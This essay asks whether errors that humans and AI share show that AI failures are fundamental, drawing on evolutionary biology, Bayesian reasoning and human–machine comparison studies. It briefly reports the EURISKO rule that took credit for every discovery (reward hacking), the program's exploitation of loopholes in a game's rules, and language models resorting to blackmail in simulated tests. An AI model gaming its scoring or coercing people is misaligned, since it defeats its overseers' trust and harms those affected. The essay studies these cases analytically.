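# Whether a failure shared with humans shows that an AI failure is fundamental

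## The question, and three meanings of "fundamental"

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make some of the same mistakes as people. They state falsehoods with confidence, and they sometimes score well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. A shared failure is a kind of error that both people and an AI system make on comparable tasks. Observers treat shared failures as evidence about intelligence itself and about how capable AI systems can become, but they seem to reach conflicting conclusions.

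An early example comes from a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave on 26 September 1985. According to *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a machine-edited transcript, an audience member asked whether computers could discover new ideas by themselves, and Feynman replied with a story about the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "try an extreme case". It raised a rule's score whenever the rule helped to produce a good result, and it tried high-scoring rules first. Lenat found that rule number 693 had reached 999 points out of 1,000. The rule was that any credit assigned should always go to rule 693. Feynman thought this showed intelligence of a labour-avoiding sort, and he ended by remarking that machines were getting close to intelligence but were showing its "necessary weaknesses".

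Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* gives the closing phrase as "the necessary weaknesses of intelligence", and so does *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026), which places it about 17 and a half minutes into the recording. The machine-edited transcript has "weaknesses of intelligent machines" instead. The difference matters a little because the transcript's wording covers only machines, while the better-attested wording covers anything intelligent, including people.

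Feynman was also retelling the story from memory, and not very accurately. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program of that name, numbers the rule H59. The program stored every concept and every rule as a record with labelled slots. A slot called Worth held a number up to 1,000 that rated how useful the record had proved, and a slot called MyCreator named the person or rule that had produced it. Whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that the rule "had learned how to cheat". Cheating suggests a motive, but none was needed, because the program made new rules by altering old ones and favoured those with high scores, so it would favour a rule that happened to collect credit. This is now called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used to train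 or test a system without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

Lenat found this type of trick hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. H59's particular weakness therefore does not seem necessary, since it resulted from giving the rules access to the records of their own performance.

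But EURISKO exploited other rules with Lenat's approval. He had it design fleets for a space-war game tournament, which it won in 1981 and 1982. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat admitted that little of this would carry over to real naval design, but he did not mind because the aim was to win the tournament. Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure depends on what someone wanted the score for.

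Feynman gave no argument for why such weaknesses should be *necessary*, and earlier in the same answers he had given reasons to doubt that human weaknesses carry over to machines in general. *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence* (Veisdal, 2019) transcribes those remarks. Feynman said that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that computers do arithmetic without the slowness and errors of human arithmetic. He read out fourteen digits, which nobody in the room was likely to repeat, and pointed out that a computer could hold 50,000. Since machines already lacked some human weaknesses, a human precedent alone does not show that a failure is a condition of intelligence.

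### What people conclude from a shared failure

Feynman's remark represents the common conclusion that the mistake comes with intelligence, so anything clever enough will make it. Others conclude that the mistake is harmless, or at least doesn't prevent intelligence, because people make it and are still intelligent.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made roughly this argument in May 2025 about hallucination, the plausible but false statements that language models present as fact. In BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, he says that hallucination does not limit Anthropic's path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or systems with intelligence at the human level or above). He suspected that models hallucinate less often than people do, though "in more surprising ways". Madhyamam also reports him saying that people make mistakes in every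 profession, including politics and the media. His claim that hallucination does not limit the path to AGI is narrower than a claim that it is harmless, though the two are easily confused.

Another conclusion is that the machine copied the mistake from people, so better training will remove it. The first claim can be true without the second. Sornette and colleagues discuss simulated scenarios in which language models resorted to blackmail. They argue that the models had absorbed coercion from the human record, where threats and one-sided bargains are common, but they doubt that developers can train it out completely. In their view, later training mostly changes which patterns appear in a model's behaviour and leaves the patterns themselves in place. Their case rests on a theory of human social relations, and a sceptic would want to see how a model behaves when trained without the coercive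 texts.

The first two conclusions conflict only if "fundamental" means both "impossible to get rid of" and "fatal to the project", which are different properties. Suppose the strong version of Feynman's claim is true, and every intelligent system must sometimes assert falsehoods with confidence. People are intelligent, so they must do this too, and doing it does not stop a system from being intelligent. That is Amodei's point about AGI, so the strong version of Feynman's claim supports Amodei's.

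### Unavoidable, design-bound, disqualifying

A failure is *unavoidable* if every possible system that faces the task under stated limits must fail in that way. The limits are part of the claim. For example, "No system can answer every question" means little unless we know how much memory the system has, what it may look up, and whether it may decline to answer.

A *design-bound* failure results from a particular architecture or training method, and would disappear if the designers changed it. It may still be hard to fix, since the change might require a lot of resources or make something else worse. For a fixed task and fixed limits, a failure cannot be both unavoidable and design-bound.

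A *disqualifying* failure keeps a system from reaching a stated goal, such as general intelligence or safe use in a hospital. This property is independent of the other two. A system may reach all its stated goals despite an unavoidable failure, while a design-bound failure may make every current product unsuitable for some job.

A user might ask a language model for a paper that supports some claim and get an author, title and year for a paper that does not exist. A model with finite memory and no catalogue that must always name a paper will sometimes answer wrongly when questions go beyond what it has stored, and so would a librarian under the same limits. These limits make some errors unavoidable, but not invented references, because the model or the librarian could always name a real paper, relevant or not. If the model may say "I don't know", it can avoid the errors too.

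Inventing references, in particular, seems to depend on the system's design. It happens because the system composes each reference piece by piece out of likely words. If the software can print only entries it finds in an attached catalogue, nonexistent papers disappear from the output. It may well still cite real papers that don't support the claim, which is a different failure and possibly a harder one to fix.

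Whether inventing references disqualifies a system depends on what the system is used for. A researcher who looks up every reference anyway loses only a few minutes to an invented one. But if a system sends legal filings to a court with nobody checking them, any invented reference is unacceptable, however good the rest of the filing is. The same failure is therefore fundamental to a particular way of generating references and to unchecked legal filing, but not to intelligence or to the researcher's use.

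The same distinctions apply to EURISKO. Its credit-taking was design-bound, and Lenat's protected code dealt with it. Faults of this kind evidently didn't stop the program from winning tournaments, but Lenat read through the fleet runs every morning and weeded out bad rules, and he put the credit for the win at 60 per cent his and 40 per cent the program's. Without his weeding, the faults might have stopped it from winning. The argument that people manage despite their mistakes has a similar gap, because people often have somebody else checking their work.

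### How a language model is made

EURISKO could not have copied H59 from human writing, because it had none to learn from. Lenat typed in its starting concepts by hand. A language model, however, could always have copied a failure from humans, and the copying could have happened at several points.

In *pretraining*, developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, to predict each next word or word fragment in large amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values to make the actual continuation more probable. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers. People write good example answers, or compare answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the result instead. Many models also write a *chain of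 thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before answering, and developers may reward chains that end in a correct result.

Human error can enter at each stage. A network that predicts human text well will also predict the misconceptions in it. In post-training, raters who prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one will pass that preference on to the model. A chain of thought may imitate human worked solutions, including their shortcuts, and an early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from.

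However, some post-training failures are not copies of human mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quotes a critic, Klein, who complains that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. If Klein is right, a model could learn to please at the expense of accuracy even if no one in its training text had ever done so. The fault would lie in the target, as it did with H59. Klein is giving an opinion about what companies reward, and does not measure how much error the reward produces.

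### Where a shared failure can come from

One possible cause of a shared failure is a common limit. People and machines both have finite memory, time and data, and where both run short of the same one, they may independently arrive at the same shortcut and the same error. Biologists would call this convergence. It is the only cause that gives much support for calling a failure "unavoidable", and only if the limit actually constrains both systems on the task in question. Feynman's fourteen digits fill a person's memory but use almost none of a computer's, so the fact that both have finite memory explains nothing there. H59 is a more promising candidate, because wherever standing depends on recorded credit, a rule in a program or an ambitious colleague can gain by getting control of the record.

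Another is that the model inherited the error from human writing or from human ratings of its answers. An inherited failure is little evidence about intelligence as such, since a system trained on different texts or ratings might lack it. Sornette and colleagues dispute the further inference that such a failure must be easy to remove. An inherited error can also reflect a limit that humans and models share. People may have written the error down because any reasoner short of time would make it, in which case it would soon return even if the texts were removed.

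The human and AI failures may also have unrelated causes. A scholar might invent a reference by combining two half-remembered papers, while a model assembles one from names and title words that often occur near the topic. The results look identical, but a fix for one would not help with the other, and the human failure would not show whether the model's will last.

Finally, the test may be at fault. An ambiguous question can make people and models "fail" together when both gave a sensible answer, and a category can be so wide that it counts different errors as the same. Amodei's comparison may have the second problem. Business Today (2025) quotes him as saying that if hallucination means "confidently saying something that's wrong", then "humans do that a lot". That is true, but the definition covers both a politician who misremembers a statistic and a model that makes up a paper, complete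 with authors and a date. Amodei's own aside about "more surprising ways" suggests that human and model errors are not much alike.

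## How much a shared failure counts as evidence

A shared failure could come from a common limit, from copying, from two unrelated causes or from a bad test, and it may look much the same in each case. It can still be evidence for one of these causes over another, but the more likely the failure would have been without that cause, the weaker the evidence is.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

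posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against its rival before the new observation, and the posterior odds are the same odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the observation is under the first hypothesis as under the rival.

Suppose people make a certain mistake, and a researcher suspects the cause is a limit that people and machines share. Before testing any AI system, she gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.2. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system should make the mistake with a probability of, say, 0.9. She then tests a language model, and it makes the mistake.

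Since the model learned from human text, it might well have made the mistake even if there were no common limit. If the probability of that is 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, so her probability rises only from 0.2 to about 0.27.

Suppose the system never saw human data. Without a common limit, it would have had to arrive at the same mistake by an unrelated route, and she might put the probability of that at 0.1. The ratio is then 9, the odds rise to 2.25, and the probability is about 0.69.

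These numbers are illustrative. The prior and the 0.9 were the same both times, so the whole difference came from how much the system depended on people.

Testing ten language models gives her less evidence than ten independent observations would, because the models learned from much of the same text and most of them share a basic design. If one of them picked up the mistake from that text, the others probably did too. She therefore can't multiply by 1.5 ten times, which would bring the probability to about 0.94.

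### Shared descent and separate origins

Biologists have the same problem with traits that many species share. The seams between the bones of a mammal's skull help the head through the birth canal, but birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too. The National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin* (2010) explains how Darwin inferred from this that the seams were present in the ancestors of mammals before live birth evolved, so they cannot have evolved to make birth easier. A biologist who found seams in thousands of mammal species would still have evidence of only one origin.

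There is better evidence that a trait arose because of the problem it solves if it evolved several times independently rather than once. Allard and Kumar call such convergence widespread in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) evolved flippers independently, which suggests that flippers are useful for moving through water.

It therefore makes sense to work out first which failures a language model inherited from humans, since it is hard to say which ones are due to a limit without knowing this. Similarly, Sober (2009) argues in *Did Darwin write the Origin backwards?* that claims about natural selection often rely on common ancestry, whereas the case for common ancestry does not need natural selection.

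However, "independently" can mean several things. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life started again from some early point, it would turn out very differently. His critics replied with long lists of traits that had evolved repeatedly. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, think that many items on these lists are compatible with Gould's view. For example, Anolis lizards on separate Caribbean islands have evolved similar body forms for similar habitats. But they all inherited much the same machinery for building a body, which may have steered them towards the same forms. If that machinery could easily have been different, the repetition tells us little about what evolution would produce from a different start. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition" and reserve "true convergence" for the others.

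Powell and Mariscal argue that a repeated outcome best supports a law-like claim when it is specific, independent and wide in scope. A few independent cases therefore count for more than dozens of dependent ones. Scope means how common the necessary conditions are. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but neither would happen on a planet without beetles or ants. Water-carrying vessels have evolved far fewer times than the beetle flowers, but the physics of moving water is the same everywhere, so Powell and Mariscal would expect such vessels on other planets too.

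The tendency of language models to repeat human misconceptions may be the same kind of regularity as the beetle flowers. It could hold for every model that learns from human text and still be no evidence about a system that learns in some other way.

Specificity matters because a vague enough trait appears almost anywhere. Gould would have accepted that fast-swimming animals tend to be streamlined, since squid and sharks are both streamlined but otherwise very different. Amodei's broad definition of hallucination describes a similarly vague trait, so it is unsurprising that people and language models share it.

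Independence is harder to judge, because a shared ingredient undermines it only if that ingredient is responsible for the feature in question. Camera-type eyes, for example, evolved separately in vertebrates, in molluscs and even in some single-celled organisms. Yet the same gene, Pax-6, sets off eye development in animals as different as vertebrates and arthropods. Powell and Mariscal do not think this makes animal eyes mere variations on something inherited, because experiments indicate that the gene does not determine the specific structures the eyes have in common.

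The same test seems right for AI. A system trained on some human data has not necessarily inherited its failures from people, because the data might not contain those failures. The calculation above would be better based on whether the training data could have taught the system this particular mistake than on whether people produced any of the data.

### From the same behaviour to the same mechanism

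If an AI's failure arose independently of the human one, the shared failure is better evidence of a common limit, but there is also one less reason to think the two failures work in the same way.

Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, considers when we can infer a shared mechanism from shared behaviour. Suppose a particular mental state causes people to behave in some way, and another species behaves in the same way. That species might have the same mental state, or a different mechanism that produces the same behaviour. If both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor that had newly evolved it, one evolutionary change can explain a shared mechanism, while two different mechanisms would require at least two changes.

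Sober defends the inference with likelihoods, rather than by treating simplicity as a good in itself. As long as descendants tend to resemble their ancestors, and lineages evolve independently after they split, people are more likely to have the mental state if their relative has it than if the relative has the alternative. The argument doesn't establish how much more likely.

If the behaviour evolved twice, however, the explanation needs two changes whether or not the mechanisms match, so the argument no longer favours a shared mechanism. Sober's example is "slave-making", which occurs in both social insects and people. The behaviours have separate origins, so we can't infer what causes the insects' behaviour from human motives. The inference to a shared mechanism also weakens between close relatives if they turn out to use different neural mechanisms. Below the level of behaviour, similar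 traits may also evolve through different genetic mechanisms, as *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* points out.

Sober's argument depends on a common cause, which could be ancestry or something else, such as teaching, since students of the same teacher tend to resemble each other. He uses the analogy of two urns of coloured balls. A single ball drawn from one urn may be evidence about the other if something links their contents, but even a thousand balls are no evidence if the urns are unconnected.

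Sober doubted that the argument extends to computers. They share no ancestors with us, and he thought that building them to produce certain behaviours arguably gives no reason to expect human-like mechanisms inside. But today's language models, which came well after he wrote, get much of their behaviour from human examples, so the connection between the urns is much stronger for them than it was for a chess program in 2000. That connection runs through text, however, which records what people wrote but not all the processes that led them to write it. A model may therefore reproduce a human error without sharing its cause, just as a student may copy a classmate's wrong answer without sharing the misunderstanding behind it.

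A language model's dependence on people is a good reason to expect human-like errors in its output, but a much weaker reason to expect those errors to have human-like causes. We have no such reason to expect even similar errors from a system that doesn't depend on people. If such a system makes a similar error anyway, a limit shared with humans becomes a serious candidate for the cause, but someone still has to show that the limit produces the error in both cases.

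### Why hard tasks might make systems alike

The contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins (2021) present in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, is also a general argument for expecting independent systems to become similar. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer workable solutions it has, so any two systems that solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other.

Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every system that solves it can also solve the other. A huge variety of networks can tell apart two simple shapes on a grey background, but most of them can't sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, since adding requirements can never increase the number of systems that meet them. On its own, it also doesn't guarantee similarity, because two very different solutions could meet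 every requirement.

Vision researchers trained networks to categorise photographs, then compared the activity inside the networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The networks had not been trained on any brain data, yet they predicted the neurons' responses better than earlier models did. Untrained networks did worse, and so did layers of the trained network that corresponded to the wrong brain area. Cao and Yamins argue that success like this would be very unlikely unless the network and the brain had something important in common, because there are far more ways to get such predictions wrong than right.

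They caution that brains face limits on energy and growth that networks do not, and that we may observe only one solution because of an accident of history. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) describes the same tension in biology. Natural selection might repeatedly find the few solutions that work well, but the outcome may also depend on the order in which random mutations appear.

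*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the informal principle into theorems about neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. The paper measures a task's difficulty for a given layer by the smallest number of units the layer can actually use while the network still solves the task to a chosen accuracy.

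Their first theorem begins with two networks whose activity matches only loosely. In two neighbouring layers, a fixed formula of weighted sums and constants converts one network's activity into the other's. Under some further conditions, many of the individual units in the earlier layer must then match one to one, apart from scaling. The guaranteed proportion is

required units ÷ total units in the layer

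If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80 per cent of the units must have a partner in the other network. If the task requires only 10, the guaranteed minimum falls to 10 per cent. The theorem is therefore strongest for networks barely large enough for their task, and it guarantees little about a network with much spare capacity.

A second group of theorems shows that minimal networks which match loosely at the final layer must also match in the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable". That seems a strong conclusion about actual brains, which may not be minimal solutions to any single task.

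### From shared successes to shared errors

The contravariance principle concerns systems that solve a task, and it gives no general reason why systems that fail at it should resemble each other. The theorems don't give one either. The second group of theorems assumes that the two systems' final layers already correspond on every input considered, so it cannot explain why the systems would make the same mistakes.

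There are usually more ways to fail than to succeed. On a question with one right option and four wrong ones, two systems that both answer correctly must give the same answer. If both answer wrongly and choose at random among the wrong options, they agree a quarter of the time. Open-ended questions have far more possible wrong answers, so independent failures should normally differ.

A detailed match between two errors needs more explanation than a match between two correct answers, but copying would explain it just as well as a common limit, and often better. *Darwin's phylogenetic reasoning* (Sober, 2017) discusses Darwin's claim that useful similarities are weaker evidence of common ancestry than neutral or harmful ones. Natural selection might produce a useful trait twice, but it has no tendency to produce the same useless one twice. Teachers use this reasoning when they suspect two pupils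 of cheating, and find the same bizarre wrong answer much more suspicious than identical correct answers.

If a language model gives the same wrong date for a battle as a popular book, the model or its sources probably copied the book, because no limit on memory or time would lead two systems to that particular date. But systems can also share an error without copying if the error is a side effect of something useful. Suppose that only a few methods can recognise objects quickly enough to be practical, and that all of them make errors on the same unusual images. Systems that independently learned to recognise objects would then share those errors. A system that had not learned the task could make quite different ones.

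The vision networks provide some evidence for errors of this kind. Cao and Yamins report that the networks' patterns of error largely matched those of people and monkeys. The developers trained the networks only for overall accuracy and did not reward any particular mistake. People labeled the training images, but the labels were correct, so the networks are much less likely to have copied their errors directly from people than a language model that repeats a misconception.

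The independence is incomplete, because people chose the photographs and categories, and the networks' design goes back to ideas inspired by neuroscience. Cao and Yamins attribute the remaining finer differences between the networks and primates to somewhat different tasks and resources. Some images are also hard for anyone to see. The result supports the moderate conclusion that competent systems can come to share errors without copying them, but it covers only one kind of task.

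### Which errors people notice

So far the researcher has chosen a mistake and then tested the AI system for it. In practice, the observation often comes first, when somebody using an AI system sees it do something that reminds them of a person and tells others about it.

Suppose a system makes 100 different kinds of error, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking human purely by coincidence. If the coincidences are independent, the chance that at least one looks human is over 99 per cent. A report that the system has made "a strikingly human mistake" was therefore almost certain whether or not the system shares a limit with humans, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the report is almost no evidence of a shared limit.

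EURISKO's most famous rule came to public attention in roughly this way. Most of the bad rules Lenat removed presumably didn't resemble anything in human life, but the one Feynman retold did.

Describing an AI error in human terms can also make it look more like a human error than it is. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines anthropomorphic bias as attributing human qualities to language models without justification. Someone with this bias may call an error "cheating" or "laziness". But people also enjoy sharing mistakes that no person would make, and a collection of those would make AI systems look stranger than they are. Collections of errors chosen because they seem human or strange don't show how often human and AI errors match.

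Shared failures are better evidence when researchers choose which human failures to look for before examining the system, and count the ones it doesn't show. Research on convergent evolution needs the same method. Powell and Mariscal concede that even if there were an impressive list of true convergences, there would be many more cases in which species began from similar conditions and did not converge.

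### Which comparisons would be most informative

The most informative system would face the same limit as people but have had no opportunity to learn the failure from them. Programs that learn a board game entirely by playing against themselves come close. If such a program made the same kind of blunder as human players when short of time, it could not have learned the blunder from human game records. But a program that only plays a board game can't invent a reference or flatter a user, so it can't be used to test many of the failures that people care about.

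EURISKO had no human text to learn from either, but it was not fully independent of human influence. Lenat decided that the program should record who had made each discovery, which is a human custom. His decision made it possible to steal credit, though he did not program the theft itself.

Complete independence from human data may be impossible for failures that involve language, because a system that had never encountered human language could hardly answer the questions. The practical alternative is to keep the human data but remove examples of the particular failure. Experiments that change a model's training can approximate this.

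Ordinary language models can still provide useful evidence when they lack a human failure. With the numbers from the start of this section, a model trained on human text would avoid the mistake with probability 0.1 if a common limit caused it, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. If the model does avoid it, the probability of a common limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. This is stronger evidence than a shared failure, because avoiding the mistake is four times as probable without the limit as with it, whereas making the mistake is only one and a half times as probable with the limit as without it. A researcher who can test only language models should therefore look hardest for human mistakes that the models had every chance to copy but do not make.

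## How to tell whether two failures are the same

To count the human mistakes that a model makes or avoids, a researcher must first decide which mistakes are the same. Similar wrong answers are not enough to show this, because different failures can produce them. Suppose a pupil and a language model both give 42 as the answer to 17 + 35. If the pupil doesn't know how to carry, she will probably also answer 64 for 28 + 46, but get 12 + 35 right. The model may get both of those sums right, and fail on 17 + 35 only when the question is worded a certain way.

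### Performance and competence

A pupil who knows how to carry could also answer 42 because she is tired. Psychologists therefore distinguish *performance* (what a system does on a given test) from *competence* (what it can do under suitable conditions). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes this distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to AI. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", although they know the past tense of "swim". They also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. Someone who speaks no Mandarin, however, can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language.

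A better test can reveal an ability that ordinary behaviour hides. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, they stared longer than at supported objects, so they apparently expected unsupported things to fall. A better test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

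Firestone wants tests of machines to be equally fair. An experimenter can put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on the people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, people see sharply only at the centre of their view, while an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) may receive the whole picture equally sharp. But the classifier must often choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually answer as they like.

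In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) ran a fairer test of whether people can understand distorted recordings that a speech recogniser classified as commands but that people reportedly heard as noise. Earlier researchers had asked listeners to write down the words, and none could. Lepori and Firestone set easier tasks. In one experiment, listeners heard the same clip forwards and backwards and picked the version that contained English. In others, listeners supplied the last word of a familiar phrase or answered a simple sum. In all five experiments, people showed some understanding that the transcription test had missed, so people and the machine differed less than the earlier results suggested.

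### Two errors in judging a model

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often apply the distinction between performance and ability to language models in only one direction. Researchers suspect that a model's success may not reflect real ability, but they seldom question whether its failure shows a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf call it *auxiliary oversight* to assume that a model that does badly on a test of an ability always lacks that ability.

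The way a researcher questions a model can cause it to fail. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, she could ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". She could also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who tried both methods and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can apparently track grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

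A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental network that can repeat an internal step many times before answering. It was given a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and it had to fill in what that was. With few repetitions the network favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks", without any retraining. Similarly, people can do sums on paper that they can't do in their heads.

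One process inside a network sometimes interferes with another. For example, researchers have trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network may already contain a general method for these sums while answers it memorised earlier still cause errors.

The other error is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means refusing to credit a system with an ability because it works differently from ours. A network with a general method for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas one that has only stored a list of sums can't, since it fails on anything outside the list. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers thought required them.

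Researchers could use this reasoning to explain away any failure by blaming something other than the ability being tested. A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell whether the ability itself is at fault. In these puzzles, ABC might become ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on analogies like this. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models do badly unless they can run a program.

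This reply is plausible, but people also have to track positions in the shuffled alphabet, so it isn't obvious that counting is separate from the task. The best check is to remove the counting and see whether the models then solve the puzzles. If they do, the failure is one of performance rather than competence, but anyone who needs a system to solve the shuffled version unaided still can't use these models.

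### The nested-grammar dispute

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can match verbs to nouns when one clause sits inside another. For example, in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", the outer noun, "keys", needs the plural verb "are", while the inner noun, "man", needs the singular "holds".

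Lakretz and colleagues tested four transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The models had trouble mainly with the inner verb. When three extra words such as "near the cabinet" separated it from its noun, accuracy fell sharply, to below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the two verb forms. A score below chance means that something was steering the models towards the wrong form. They may have matched the inner verb to the outer noun.

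Lakretz and colleagues compared the transformers with people from an earlier experiment in Italian, who had done better. The first version of their paper was titled *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), but the published title turned this contrast into a question.

Andrew Lampinen objected that the people and the models had not taken the same test. According to Millière and Rathkopf's account, the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, with nothing explaining the task. Lampinen therefore added a few worked examples to the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

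He also re-examined the human results. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after training. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Comparing models with an imagined person who never loses track of a nested clause would be an example.

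The examples may have taught the models something rather than revealed what they could already do. A few sentences could hardly teach English agreement, but they might teach a narrower trick that works on the test. The training that people received might have done the same, so this possibility doesn't justify the original comparison.

Lampinen's result removes the evidence that only models have this failure, but it doesn't quite establish that people share it. People and models both did badly at first, though probably in different ways. People near chance on their first attempts were perhaps guessing, whereas the models without examples were wrong more often than guessing would explain.

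### Whether two systems fail on the same items

Researchers can also compare failures item by item. If two systems have the same weakness, they should tend to fail on the same items. However, two systems that are usually right will agree on most items anyway, so some of the agreement means nothing. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measure *error consistency* with a statistic called kappa:

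kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same items.

Suppose two systems are each right on 80 per cent of items. By chance, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. In a test of 100 items, each system makes 20 errors, and they share 12 of them instead of the 4 expected by chance. Kappa can't distinguish copying from a common limit, because it would also be 0.5 if one system copied the other's results on half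 the items and answered the rest independently with the same accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image classifiers. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The pictures included ordinary photographs, outline drawings, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The cue-conflict pictures gave these results for people and two of the networks, a standard one called ResNet-50 and one called CORnet-S, whose designers took the brain as their model:

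| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks made much the same errors as each other, but these mostly differed from people's errors. The consistency between their errors and people's was also close to zero for outline drawings, but on silhouettes the more accurate networks were somewhat closer to people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the networks very likely use different strategies.

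This seems to conflict with Cao and Yamins' report that the error patterns of vision networks largely match those of people and monkeys. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that most earlier comparisons pooled their results across pictures or across people. Two systems may both tend to mistake cats for dogs and still do so on different pictures. CORnet-S had done well in an earlier, pooled comparison of errors. So the evidence that vision networks share human errors is stronger for broad patterns than for individual pictures.

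*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy between two systems limits how high their kappa can be. If one system is perfect and the other isn't, kappa is always 0, and if both are perfect it is undefined. On the silhouettes, the average person was right 75 per cent of the time and the average network 54 per cent. Two systems with those scores must disagree on at least 21 per cent of items, so their kappa can't exceed about 0.56. The limit may be much lower for cue-conflict pictures, if the shape counts as the right answer and networks tend to follow the texture. Part of the gap between 0.331 and 0.068 may therefore reflect how often the networks failed rather than which items they failed on.

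*LAION-C* (2025) found closer agreement. It tested newer vision models on images unlike those they usually learn from, and reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, though it still describes the behavioural differences as quite large. Its images differed from those used in 2020, so the higher kappas don't prove that models have become more human.

Kappa also depends on the test having the right answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people questions from nine tests of AI's social and common-sense reasoning. On average, people's responses agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. In a test about supportive remarks the figure was 45 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is unsupportive according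 to the answer key, but people on average rated it moderately supportive. If a model agreed with the people, kappa would count this as a shared error, even though the only error may be in the answer key.

### Puzzles with equally large errors

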